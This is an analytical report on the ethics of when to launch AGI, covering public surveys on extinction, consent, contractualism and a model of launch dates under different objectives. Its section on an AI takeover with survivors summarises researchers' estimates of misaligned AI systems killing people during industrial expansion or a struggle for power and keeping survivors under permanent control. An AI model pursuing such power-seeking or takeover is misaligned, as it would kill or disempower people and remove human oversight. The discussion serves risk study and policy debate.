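The sterilisation version is closest to the same-deaths test, because the catastrophe kills nobody. Most participants still ranked 100% sterility as the worst outcome. Sympathy for people who want children could explain that ranking, but not why 47% of the British participants thought the difference between 80% and 100% was greater than the difference between 0% and 80%. They must also have been thinking of either the end of humanity or the hardships of the last generation. The US result is weaker, since the rise from 19% to 29% was not quite statistically significant.

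Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. They suggest that more people might agree with Parfit on reflection, partly because participants who did better on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. That evidence is modest, since the effect was small in the US sample and participants may have guessed from the reminder about long-term consequences which answer the researchers had in mind.

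The same team ran the replications in the US and student samples, and no independent group seems to have published one. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the simpler question of whether extinction would be bad. Between 66% and 70% said yes in two US samples (185 and 251 people) and a Chinese sample (143 people). Most of the others thought it would be neither good nor bad.

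When Coleman and colleagues asked why extinction would be bad, the reasons people endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who died. The first two concern losses beyond the deaths themselves, so many people do seem to think that extinction is bad for more than the deaths it involves. But few can think the loss is astronomical, since US participants ranked reducing the risk of extinction sixth out of eight public priorities, behind healthcare and law and order, even though the typical US estimate of the risk this century was about 5%.

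### A dictatorship that kills nobody

Suppose a world government takes power without bloodshed. It keeps the hospitals running and never executes anyone, but it bans elections and free speech, and its AI-run police make it impossible to overthrow. Everyone now alive lives exactly as long as they would have in a free world. Someone whose only aim is to minimise deaths has no reason to prefer the free world.

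Most people would prefer a free society to a dictatorship that killed nobody, and some would give up lives for it. Many have gone to war to keep a tyrant from ruling them, knowing that some of them would die. Someone who thinks the badness of extinction reduces to deaths could reply that real dictatorships kill people through purges, famines and wars, so opposing them also saves lives. That is a good reason to fear dictatorship in practice, but it does not explain why people would object to one that killed nobody.

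Weighting years of life by their quality could account for the harm of the dictatorship. If a year under the dictatorship is worth 0.8 of a free year, a person with 40 years left loses the equivalent of eight free years. The weights would have to cover freedom as well as health, because this dictator keeps people healthy.

Torres can also consistently call the dictatorship terrible, because an equivalence view is about extinction and humanity survives under the dictatorship. A person can therefore believe that extinction is bad only because of the deaths and suffering it involves, and still aim for more than avoiding deaths. Bostrom counts a permanent tyranny as an existential catastrophe, so under Maxipok it is as bad as extinction.

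### An AI takeover with survivors

An AI takeover could kill everyone or leave many people alive under the permanent control of AI systems. Ryan Greenblatt gives his most detailed estimate of the deaths in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AI systems take over, he expects about half of the people then alive to die, with a 25% chance of extinction. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the subject very speculative.

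Greenblatt expects survivors mainly because AI systems could spare people with little sacrifice. Systems that expanded their industry as fast as possible would probably kill humanity as a side effect, for example by boiling the oceans. Keeping people alive would slow this expansion by perhaps less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources eventually available to the systems. Even a very weak motive to keep people alive could therefore be enough. It might come from training, or from a deal with aliens who cared about human survival. Greenblatt thinks it about 70% likely that some such motive would exist and be sufficient.

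Industrial expansion still accounts for most of his extinction risk, at about 15%. AI systems might also kill people to win or keep power. If expansion did not wipe everyone out, he guesses that this struggle for power would kill about a quarter of people on average, with a 5% chance of extinction. A small part of the risk comes from AI systems that actively want people dead. Adding everything up, he gets a 25% chance that everyone dies and expects about 35% of people to die in the remaining cases:

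0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51, or about half of humanity.

Greenblatt defines death broadly enough to include turning someone into a very different person, or copying their mind onto a computer, if they did not agree and would not accept it on reflection. There could therefore be fewer deaths in the ordinary sense.

In an earlier discussion under Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?*, Greenblatt estimated a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, then lowered the estimate to about 20%. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, wrote there that a takeover had "more like a 50% than a 99% chance" of killing billions. He thought humanity was most likely to die if rival AI systems fought each other and had to seize resources quickly. He also thought relatively weak AI systems might kill many people because they had no other way to make sure of winning.

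Soares is much more pessimistic. He argues that an AI system could use the atoms in people's bodies for something else, and that humanity, if left alone, might build a rival superintelligence. He also thinks making an AI care about people even slightly is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem. One reader of Greenblatt's notes agreed that slight care could save humanity, but put the probability of such care at no more than 10% to 15%.

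These are all guesses about the motives of systems that nobody has built, and they matter little to the people who made them. Greenblatt thinks that, for most worldviews, whether a takeover would kill 25% or 90% of people should hardly affect what anyone does. Christiano finds a 10% chance of billions of deaths as unacceptable as a 90% chance, and he also cares about humanity building a flourishing civilisation.

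The number of people a takeover would kill matters to someone who counts only deaths. Suppose that survivors of a takeover got the same life-saving medicine as people after a successful launch. Under the earlier assumptions, a year's delay would have to cut the takeover risk by about 3 percentage points to break even if a takeover killed 25% of people, but by only about 0.8 points if it killed 90%. The number of survivors would not affect the threshold for someone who minimised existential risk and considered any permanent takeover a catastrophe.

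A pandemic and an AI takeover could have the same register of deaths if each killed the same half of humanity on the same dates and the survivors lived equally long. Survivors of the pandemic could rebuild and govern themselves, but survivors of the takeover would have no say in what happened next, and the long-term value of the future would depend on what the AI systems did with it.

### Which objectives reduce to deaths

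The table compares each of the four cases with killing everyone now. It assumes that the last generation in the childless world lives comfortably, and that survivors of the other disasters live as long as they would have otherwise.

| Objective | Childless world | 99% die, then recovery | Dictatorship that kills nobody | Takeover that kills half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest deaths in a fixed period | Not bad | 99% as bad | Not bad | Half as bad |
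| Most remaining years for people now alive | Not bad | About 99% as bad | Not bad | About half as bad |
| Most quality-adjusted years for people now alive | Not bad | About 99% as bad, or slightly worse | Depends on the quality of life | Half as bad, or worse if survivors live badly |
| Lowest existential risk | Just as bad | Not a catastrophe | Just as bad | Just as bad, if it ruins the future for good |
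| Most valuable future | Almost as bad | Much less bad | Depends on how much worse the future is | Depends on what the AI systems do |

By definition, minimising deaths over a fixed period reduces to avoiding deaths. Maximising the remaining years of people now alive also reduces to avoiding deaths, as long as the dates of deaths count as well as their number, because the date of each death determines how many years that person gets. Simply counting deaths is usually a poor substitute for counting the years people have left, but it works much better if AGI would give old and young alike another 1,400 years.

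When years of life are weighted by quality, the objective reduces to avoiding deaths only if life is equally good in the outcomes being compared. Deaths can still be a good indicator, as in Bostrom's model, where the length of life after AGI matters far more than its quality.

Reducing existential risk is a different aim from avoiding deaths, because an existential catastrophe can kill nobody and a disaster that kills billions can leave humanity's prospects intact. The two aims lead to the same choice in one narrow case, when developers must pick between two designs to launch on the same day and the only possible disaster is that everyone dies. The design with fewer expected deaths then also has the lower existential risk. The aims can lead to different choices when developers can wait, because people who die during a delay add to the death toll but not to the existential risk.

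Death tolls are still a rough guide to existential risk. Nobody knows how well civilisation would recover from losing half or nearly all of its people, and more deaths probably make a full recovery less likely. A follower of Maxipok therefore has reason to fear a war that kills billions, even if enough people would survive to rebuild.

If the objective is to make the future as valuable as possible, each death is a loss, but in a long future the deaths of everyone now alive are a tiny part of the total value at stake. If only people now alive count, this objective becomes the same as maximising their remaining life and welfare, and so gives deaths the same weight.

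Someone could defend the reduction by counting every life that never begins as a death. Extinction would then be bad only because of deaths, but the childless world would contain billions of deaths of people who never lived.

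## Consent, rights and fairness as limits on the risk

Launching AGI could wrong the people it endangers even if it were the better choice under every objective. Someone might accept Bostrom's estimate that AGI would greatly lengthen the average life, yet deny that a company may risk eight billion lives without people's consent. This objection rests on moral views based on constraints rather than objectives.

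### Causing deaths and allowing them

The philosopher Philippa Foot imagined rescuers hurrying to save five people from drowning. They may carry on without helping another person in danger elsewhere, but they may not drive over a man who is trapped on the road. One person dies in either case, but most people think killing him is much worse than failing to save him.

A developer that launches a dangerous system risks killing people, while one that waits lets people die of diseases it did not cause. If Foot is right, a death caused by the launch should count for more than a death from disease during the wait.

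If causing a death is ten times as bad as allowing one, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay falls from 0.75 percentage points to 0.075. This weighting is still a form of maximising rather than a constraint, because enough lives saved would justify any launch.

The comparison with Foot's rescuers is inexact because the man on the road gains nothing from the rescue, while the people AGI might kill are mostly the same people it might save. People may accept a danger for their own benefit, so it matters a great deal whether they have accepted this one.

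### When a government enforces the delay

A company that chooses to wait only allows deaths. A government that bans AGI stops other people from preventing them, which looks more like causing harm. A man who holds a gun to a surgeon's head until her patient dies has done something far worse than a surgeon who never took the case. If a ban counts as causing deaths in this way, the extra weight applies to both sides and the break-even returns to 0.75 points.

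But AGI endangers everyone, whereas the surgeon's operation endangers only her patient. A police officer who stops an ambulance from speeding through a crowded playground does not kill the patient inside, even if the patient dies. Similarly, few people would say that medicines regulators who hold back an untested drug kill the patients who die while it is being tested, but many would blame regulators for blocking a drug they knew to be safe.

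A government that enforces a ban on launch can therefore still be allowing deaths rather than causing them, but only while the launch risk is real. If it kept the ban after the danger had passed, it would come much closer to causing them, like the man with the gun.

Companies sometimes defend a launch by arguing that a less careful rival would otherwise go first. If reducing risk is an objective, this is a good argument when it is true, because the more careful launch leaves everyone safer. It fails under a strict constraint against imposing risk, just as a strict constraint against killing forbids killing even to stop someone else from killing more people. Many people reject constraints that strict, but the argument also serves the interests of the companies that make it.

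### Risks that people may impose on each other

An absolute ban on endangering others would forbid many ordinary activities. Decker argues that people who believe in rights cannot oppose AGI without hypocrisy, because they endanger others whenever they drive to work or talk to someone while carrying the flu. He therefore thinks the debate must turn to the size of the risk.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks that whether a risk is acceptable depends on more than its size. In his view, everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks by others, but this right can be overridden when the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, drivers endanger pedestrians, but most pedestrians also benefit from road transport, everyone must follow the same traffic rules, and an injured person can claim compensation.

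AGI meets some of these conditions. Its developers would die in a failed launch along with everyone else. But nobody could pay or receive compensation after extinction, and the developers would earn far more than other people from a success.

Many people might also get nothing. If a launch has a 10% chance of killing everyone, a woman with 40 years left who never receives the new medicine can expect only 36. She bears the risk entirely for the benefit of others. On Hansson's view, a developer would need to guarantee her a share of the benefits before exposing her to the risk. Someone who maximises life-years could accept her loss if the average gain were high enough.

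### Häggström's case for consent

In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) imagines a family in a taxi at a canal bridge that has begun to rise. The driver offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the GPT-5 model. The driver asked his passengers, but Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

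Häggström adds that in both cases the possible harm is vastly greater than the intended benefit. That claim is reasonable for a chatbot, but much less so for a system that might give people another 1,400 years. The taxi analogy would be closer if a passenger were having a heart attack and the hospital were across the canal. Jumping the gap might then be sensible, but the driver should still ask the passengers. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery also implies a need for consent, because a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds.

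Developers also cannot settle the matter by choosing a risk that seems acceptable to them. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has called the highest chance of extinction that a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and put his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because after 35 releases with a 2% risk each, humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. He also thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

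Häggström rejects requiring everyone's agreement, because giving each of eight billion people a veto would amount to prohibition, and would have stopped most of the technological progress that made the world rich. But he also reports Hansson's warning that anything less than a veto should not be called informed consent, since it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters are well informed. In his 2026 essay, he sets the threshold at "a solid majority of the world's population".

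Majority consent would leave many people exposed to the risk against their will. If two-thirds of humanity agreed to a launch with a 10% risk, some 2.7 billion people would not have agreed, and the expected deaths among them would be about 270 million. Häggström can answer that democracies often impose risks on people who voted against them, for example by building nuclear power stations. That makes a vote a source of legitimate authority, but the people who voted against the launch still have not consented to it, and their rights still limit what the majority may do.

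A vote on this scale would also be very hard to hold. American elections cover about 4% of humanity, and billions of people live under governments they cannot vote out. The nearest practical substitute may be a treaty among many governments, including some that never consult their citizens.

### People who cannot agree, or did not agree to wait

Future people cannot consent, so the usual remedy is for someone to decide on their behalf, as parents do when they agree to a child's operation. But a parent knows which child to protect, whereas an AGI launch would change who is born. People born after a launch who have good lives could hardly complain about it, because they would not exist without it. Finneron-Burns argues that if the launch kills everyone, there will be no later people to complain.

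A consent requirement therefore protects living people much better than it protects the future. The case for protecting the future needs another basis, such as Frick's view of humanity's value.

Delaying AGI raises a different problem, because nobody asked the people who would die without it whether they agreed to wait. One reply is that people need permission to endanger others but not to leave them alone. For example, a dying man may take an experimental drug at his own risk, but he may not insist on a treatment that could kill his neighbours. This reply is strong as long as the danger to others is serious.

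Another option is to let a majority decide about waiting as well as launching. A simple majority rule gives neither side an advantage, but Häggström's "solid" majority favours waiting. If launching required 60% support and 55% of people wanted it, the other 45% would get their way. The best reason for the higher threshold is that voters can reconsider a delay next year but can never reverse extinction. However, people who die during that year cannot reconsider either, so the threshold should not be so high that a small minority could block a launch for ever.

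### Contractualism and risk

Contractualists ask whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind an act. They compare people's objections one at a time, so small benefits to a billion people cannot together outweigh one person's terrible loss. When an act is risky, *ex ante* contractualists compare each person's prospects beforehand, while *ex post* contractualists compare what people end up losing.

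In one of Frick's examples, a virus will kill a million children unless they receive a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a paralysed leg. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death. Every child has better prospects with the second vaccine, so Frick, who judges *ex ante*, would choose it. An *ex post* contractualist would object that about 1,000 children would die, and that each would lose far more than the use of a leg.

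The two approaches can conflict in the same way over AGI. Suppose everyone is 30 and will die at 70 without AGI. Launching it would certainly kill 1% of people, chosen at random, and lengthen the lives of the rest. The table shows the results of three tests for a launch that adds 20 years and for one that adds 1,360.

| What the contractualist compares | Survivors gain 20 years | Survivors gain 1,360 years |
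|---|---|---|
| Each person's expected remaining years | 59.4 with AGI, 40 without: launch | 1,386 with AGI, 40 without: launch |
| The largest loss to any one person | 40 years if killed, 20 if AGI is refused: do not launch | 40 years if killed, 1,360 if AGI is refused: launch |
| The earliest death anyone suffers | Age 30 with AGI, 70 without: do not launch | Age 30 with AGI, 70 without: do not launch |

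Everyone would accept both launches based on their prospects. If we judge by losses, the first launch is wrong, and the second is wrong only if dying at 30 is worse than missing another 1,360 years. The last test favours waiting less in the real world, because disease already kills small children every day, and AGI might have saved some of them.

A failed AGI launch would probably kill everyone at once. Someone who judges by prospects sees no difference between a 1% chance of this and the certain death of a random 1% of people, since each person has a 1% chance of dying either way. Judging by losses is harder, because there will most likely be no victims. If even a 1% chance of a victim is enough to forbid an act, almost every large project is forbidden. Many *ex post* contractualists would therefore discount an objection by the chance that anyone will have it.

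On that version, a launch certain to kill 82 million people can be wrong while a 1% chance of killing all 8.2 billion is acceptable. Most people react the same way to the deal that kills 97%, but in that case too, only the gamble with everyone's life could end humanity.

Judging by prospects, if strictly applied, has the awkward result of favouring an immediate launch even if the risk is high and falling fast. If the choice is between launching today at a 10% risk and launching next year at 9%, a healthy 20-year-old loses about 14 expected years from the earlier date (1% of 1,400), while a patient with a month to live loses 1,260 from the later one. Contractualists compare objections one at a time, so the patient's is stronger than that of any young person, however many young people there are. Next year, another such patient will have the same objection to waiting.

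Contractualists can avoid this by giving people whom others endanger a stronger objection than people whom others fail to rescue. But they then need the distinction between causing and allowing deaths after all.

### What risk the public would accept

In the most informative survey on acceptable risk, Noetel and his colleagues polled 933 Australians in 2025 (Noetel 2026, *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*). Of these, 94% expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, in which a passenger has a 1-in-30-million risk of death per flight. The question included no benefit in exchange for more danger, so respondents gave up nothing by choosing this standard.

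Two other questions did include a trade-off. Noetel describes them without quoting their wording:

- 80% would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%.
- Half would refuse even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for a solution to climate change and 20 more years of life.

These people were not maximising their own remaining years. Someone with 40 years left who did so would accept a risk of death of up to 33% to gain another 20 years. They were probably not minimising deaths either. If AGI could end all deaths, a ten-year delay would allow about 620 million deaths and prevent at most 370 million in expectation. Anyone who thinks causing a death is at least 1.7 times as bad as allowing one could still support the delay. But many respondents may not have believed that AI would save so many lives, and Noetel's summary gives no indication that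 the delay question mentioned lives saved.

If half of Australians would refuse a 1% risk on those terms, there is no solid majority for accepting it, at least in Australia. Häggström notes that Amodei has put the chance of a catastrophe at between 10% and 25%.

American polls have asked mostly about speed. In October 2026, 64% of US adults told the Associated Press and the research centre NORC that AI was developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% said "too slow", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). The result depends on the options offered. In December 2025, Fox News pollsters asked 1,001 registered voters to choose between careful development to manage risks and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, and eight in ten chose careful development. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reported that in a Politico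 poll of 2,064 adults in mid-September 2026, 48% supported pausing AI development to reduce the risks, 31% supported continuing and 22% were unsure.

That month was an unusual time to ask. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic a few days earlier, after millions of people discovered that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction. But *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023) had already found 51% in favour of a pause in 2023. The polling company YouGov had framed the question differently and found between 58% and 61% in favour.

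Wanting AI to slow down is also different from wanting it to stop. YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults in September 2026 for CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). Very few wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. The United States can slow down and still lead China only if China slows down too or is already well behind, but a poll does not make respondents choose between a slower pace and a lead.

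In Bostrom's model, young people had the most to gain from waiting, and in the Fox News and Associated Press polls, people under 30 were more worried or more cautious than older people. The reason may be that they fear for their jobs, however, and CBS News found that opinions did not closely follow age.

None of these answers amounts to consent. A person consents to a particular act by particular people, after learning what it involves and knowing that the answer will count. Poll respondents answer a hypothetical question in a few seconds. Even those who expect AI to cause human extinction may not have thought hard about it. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI among their two most important issues.

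Informing people first would help, but the result may depend on who informs them. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people at a Harvard event about Soares's book. The respondents' median estimate of the risk of extinction or severe disempowerment from unimpeded AI development rose from about 50% to 70% during the event, where Soares spoke. The audience had chosen to come, and another speaker might have lowered their estimates.

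Polls are better evidence that people have not consented to a risk than that they have, because consent requires understanding and refusal does not. Surgeons, for example, must respect a competent patient's refusal even if the patient has barely read the leaflet. Developers who go ahead at full speed therefore cannot claim that the public has tacitly accepted the risk, at least in the United States and Australia, which together hold less than 5% of the world's people. Some developers have hardly tried to find out what risk the public would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of AI companies' safety policies, gave one developer zero for consulting the public on how much risk to tolerate.

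## One launch decision judged by each objective

Suppose most of humanity had agreed to let someone choose the launch date for AGI. That person would still need an objective, and the best date could differ by decades depending on the objective chosen.

In the example below, an AGI launched today would have a 50% chance of killing everyone at once. Safety work cuts that risk by 10% a year, which makes *r* about 0.105. The background existential hazard *b* is 0.1% a year, and a successful launch ends it. The results are this report's own calculations, using Bostrom's formula for life-years, the survival rule, and two further rules, one for deaths and one for the value of the future.

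### A launch rule for deaths

Someone who minimises deaths among people now alive wants as many of them as possible to survive both the wait and the launch. If *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before AGI and *p* is the launch risk after *t* years, each person's chance of surviving both is

e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*).

This is the formula for humanity's chance of survival with the death rate *m*₀ in place of the background hazard *b*. As before, the best time to launch is when the yearly gain in safety equals the yearly cost of waiting:

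*rp* = *m*₀(1 − *p*), so *p* = *m*₀ / (*m*₀ + *r*).

With a death rate of 2.5% a year, as in Bostrom's model, the acceptable risk is 19.2%, and the launch risk reaches that level after 9.1 years. Maximising life-years gives almost the same wait, 9.4 years. In Bostrom's appendix on quality of life, his rule without discounting approaches the rule for minimising deaths as life after AGI gets better.

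At the present death rate of 0.75%, the acceptable risk is only 6.6% and the wait is 19 years. For people now alive, the best wait is in between, at about 15 years, because their death rate will rise as they age. A constant 0.75% suits a government that also counts children born during the wait.

### A launch rule for the value of the future

To maximise the value of the future, one also has to decide what a failed launch leaves behind. Suppose that AI systems kill everyone and build a civilisation of their own, and let *a* be the value of that civilisation as a share of the value of ours. A failed launch then loses only 1 − *a* of the future's value, so expected value after a wait of *t* years is

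e^(−*bt*) × [1 − *p*(1 − *a*)].

Here *p*(1 − *a*) takes the place of *p* in the survival formula. Expected value is highest when *p*(1 − *a*) equals *b* / (*b* + *r*), so the acceptable launch risk is

*p* = *b* / [(*b* + *r*)(1 − *a*)].

The formula assumes that a background catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, would leave nothing of value. It also leaves out the benefits lost during the wait, which are tiny if the future is long.

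If an AI civilisation is worth nothing, this objective is the same as the survival rule, and the best wait is 38 years. The best wait falls to 31 years if the AI civilisation is worth half as much as ours, and to 16 years if it is worth 90% as much. Above about 98%, the best time to launch is today, even at a 50% risk. An AI civilisation full of suffering would have a negative value, and if it were as bad as ours is good, the best wait would be 44 years.

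### The results

The death estimates start in 2027 and come from the United Nations projections in Statistics Times' *World death and birth rate* (2024). They include the deaths of some people not yet born, so the last column slightly understates how many people now alive would survive.

| Objective | Best wait | Launch risk by then | Deaths during the wait | Chance that humanity survives | Share of people now alive who survive the wait and launch |
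|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (launch today) | 0 years | 50% | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Fewest deaths, at a death rate of 2.5% | 9 years | 19% | 0.6 billion | 80% | 75% |
| Most life-years for people now alive | 9 years | 19% | 0.6 billion | 81% | 75% |
| Most valuable future, if an AI civilisation is worth nine tenths of ours | 16 years | 9.4% | 1.2 billion | 89% | 78% |
| Fewest deaths, at a death rate of 0.75% | 19 years | 6.6% | 1.4 billion | 92% | 77% |
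| Most valuable future, if an AI civilisation is worth half of ours | 31 years | 1.9% | 2.5 billion | 95.1% | 68% |
| Lowest existential risk | 38 years | 0.9% | 3.3 billion | 95.4% | 60% |

None of these objectives justifies a launch in the next nine years. People who disagree about whether to launch in 2036 or 2065 could therefore support the same policy until 2036, if they agree on the risks.

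Waiting 38 years instead of nine means about 2.6 billion more deaths before the launch. That is well above the 1.8 billion expected at the present death rate, because the world's population is growing and ageing. Yearly deaths are projected to rise from 65 million in 2027 to 105 million in 2064. The projections put deaths in 2025 at 63 million, which matches the figure from Our World in Data.

Even the longest wait, 38 years, leads to fewer expected deaths than launching today. An immediate launch would kill 4.1 billion people in expectation. Waiting 38 years and then launching would lead to about 3.4 billion expected deaths, or roughly 3.7 billion including the chance of a background catastrophe.

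Delaying the launch from year 31 to year 38, the longest wait, raises humanity's chance of survival by only 0.3 percentage points, and about 700 million people die during those seven years. Someone who cares mainly about existential risk but gives some weight to people now alive might reasonably launch several years before year 38.

Two people can also choose nearly the same date for unrelated reasons. Someone who is fairly relaxed about what replaces humanity, and thinks an AI civilisation would be worth nine tenths of ours, would launch after 16 years. Someone who wants to give people now alive the best chance of surviving, perhaps because she cares only about her own family, would launch at about the same time.

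### How the starting risk changes the answer

Launching immediately is best under every objective if the launch risk is already below about 0.9%. Further waiting then adds more danger than it removes, even for someone who cares only about humanity's survival. The table gives the best wait in years for other starting risks, still assuming that the risk falls by 10% a year. The column for deaths uses the 0.75% death rate.

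| Launch risk today | Most life-years | Fewest deaths | Most value, AI civilisation worth nine tenths | Most value, AI civilisation worth half | Lowest existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 16 |
| 10% | 0 | 4 | 1 | 16 | 22 |
| 25% | 3 | 13 | 9 | 25 | 31 |
| 50% | 9 | 19 | 16 | 31 | 38 |
| 95% | 15 | 25 | 22 | 37 | 44 |

If launching AGI today carried a 5% risk of human extinction, someone who counts deaths or life-years would launch immediately, while someone who minimises existential risk would wait 16 years. Waiting would raise humanity's chance of survival from 95% to 97.5%, but about 1.2 billion people would die in the meantime. Launching today would kill 410 million people in expectation.

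The choice of objective therefore decides whether to launch today only when the risk is between about 0.9% and 19%. Every objective in the table favors launching below that range and waiting above it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that AGI built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so they can oppose a launch without giving any weight to future generations.

Many AI researchers give estimates inside the disputed range. The research group AI Impacts asked researchers how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question combined, 51% of researchers gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

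These figures are only a rough guide to the risk of launching today. The researchers answered in December 2024, only about 10% of those invited replied, and staff at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented. The respondents were also estimating the risk from AI as they expected people to develop it, presumably after more safety work. Launching a superintelligence today, without that work, would be more dangerous.

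### If waiting brings no safety

If *r* is zero, the launch risk stays at 50% however long people wait, and waiting only adds deaths and background danger. The acceptable risk rises to 97% for someone who maximises life-years and to 100% for someone who minimises deaths or existential risk, so all of them would launch immediately.

This agreement depends on the background hazard lasting for ever. If it ended by itself after a century, humanity would have about a 90% chance of surviving without AGI. Someone who minimises existential risk would then refuse any launch with a risk above 9.5%, while someone who maximises life-years would still accept a risk of almost 97%. Their moral disagreement would be at its widest, because no later launch date could satisfy them both.

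A delay could produce almost no safety progress if safety research requires access to the most advanced systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) attributes to its opponents the argument that if progress on alignment depends on frontier research, slowing that research gains much less safety. This is a stronger objection to a ban on building advanced systems than to a pause before deploying one, because developers can study the finished system during the pause.

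### Separating moral from factual disagreement

Two people who favour different launch dates may disagree about who counts, what to measure, or the facts. If they would still choose different dates after accepting the same probabilities, at least part of their disagreement is moral.

**Who counts.** In the main example, including future generations doubles the wait from 19 years to 38. Counting AI minds as well can shorten it again, depending on how good their civilisation would be. Häggström was 58 when he attacked Bostrom's paper, so judged only by his own remaining years, he had more to gain from an early launch than most people, yet he called the case for speed abhorrent. One reason is his concern for future generations, but he also fears that AI will kill him before he is 65, so his dispute with Bostrom is partly a factual one about the risk.

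Minimising deaths and maximising life-years give nearly the same launch date only because AGI is assumed to give people 1,400 years of life. If it added just 20 years to the average life, someone maximising life-years would wait more than 19 years instead of nine, because a successful launch would be worth much less. The date that minimises deaths up to the launch would stay the same, because that count ignores how long the survivors live.

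The value of an AI civilisation depends on both moral and factual questions. One person might value it at half of ours because they think there is a 50% chance that AI systems will feel nothing. Another might be sure that AI systems will be conscious but think a life without friendship is worth half as much. Both would launch after 31 years, but only the first would change the date after learning more about consciousness.

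With *r* at 0.105, the launch risk halves every 6.6 years. Two people with the same objective whose estimates of today's risk differ by a factor of ten will choose launch dates 22 years apart, as long as both think it is too early to launch now. That gap is slightly larger than the 19 years between the launch date that minimises deaths and the one that minimises existential risk.

Estimates differ by at least that much. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, said 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" but that nobody knows how to estimate the chance, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

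Sceptics question the basis for such numbers. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that scientific claims must be open to disproof. Eric Xing, who has doctorates in microbiology and computer science, adds that making a virus is delicate and that one wrong step ruins the result. His point makes one route to extinction less likely but does not rule out the others.

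Uncertainty about the starting risk does not by itself change the best date. Someone who thinks a 5% risk and a 95% risk are equally likely should plan as if the risk were 50%, because all the rules depend only on the average. The plan should change when evidence favours one figure over the other.

The speed of safety progress matters even more, because it determines how much the best wait differs between objectives. The table shows these waits in years for a starting risk of 50%.

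| Yearly fall in launch risk | Most life-years | Fewest deaths, at a death rate of 0.75% | Lowest existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 16 | 170 |
| 10% | 9 | 19 | 38 |
| 50% | 4 | 6 | 8 |

If safety work halves the risk every year, people with very different values can agree to wait about six years without giving up much. If it removes only 1% of the risk a year, they have hardly any room to compromise.

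Better medicine could also bring the launch dates chosen under different objectives closer together. Bostrom considers a world where people expect age-related decline to slow by 90% within five years, even without AGI. Most people could then expect to live long enough to wait 50 years for a much safer launch. In the main example, if medicine cut the death rate to 0.1% a year, the same as the background existential hazard, minimising deaths and minimising existential risk would both mean waiting 38 years, even though their supporters would still disagree about whether future generations count.

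We cannot tell from people's policy preferences which of these beliefs and values they hold. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher who put the launch risk at 50% could favour that under any objective in the first table, but one who put it at 5% would need a reason beyond the deaths and life-years of people now alive.

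### What the model leaves out

The model's most serious omission is competition. It has one decision-maker who can pick any launch date, but several companies and governments are developing AI. Suppose a careful developer wants to wait 38 years but expects a rival to launch after nine, with a 30% risk. By then, the careful developer's own system would carry a 19% risk. Launching just before the rival would raise humanity's chance of survival from about 70% to about 80%, so a developer who cares only about existential risk would launch at the date that maximises life-years. The rival may foresee this and launch even earlier.

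*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model of such a race and reaches a similar conclusion. The developers who worry most about existential risk, and about their rivals' weaker safeguards, have the strongest incentive to race. A single planner choosing for everyone would have no such incentive and would deploy AGI only when the total expected gain exceeded the expected loss from ruin.

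A long pause could also collapse and lead to a hurried launch, which might be more dangerous than a planned launch on the same day. If it were no more dangerous, the chance of collapse would be no argument against waiting, since launching that day was always an option. If it were twice as dangerous, and the pause had a 5% chance of collapsing each year, the wait that minimises existential risk would fall from 38 years to 32. With a yearly chance of collapse above about 10%, launching today at a 50% risk would be better than starting the pause.

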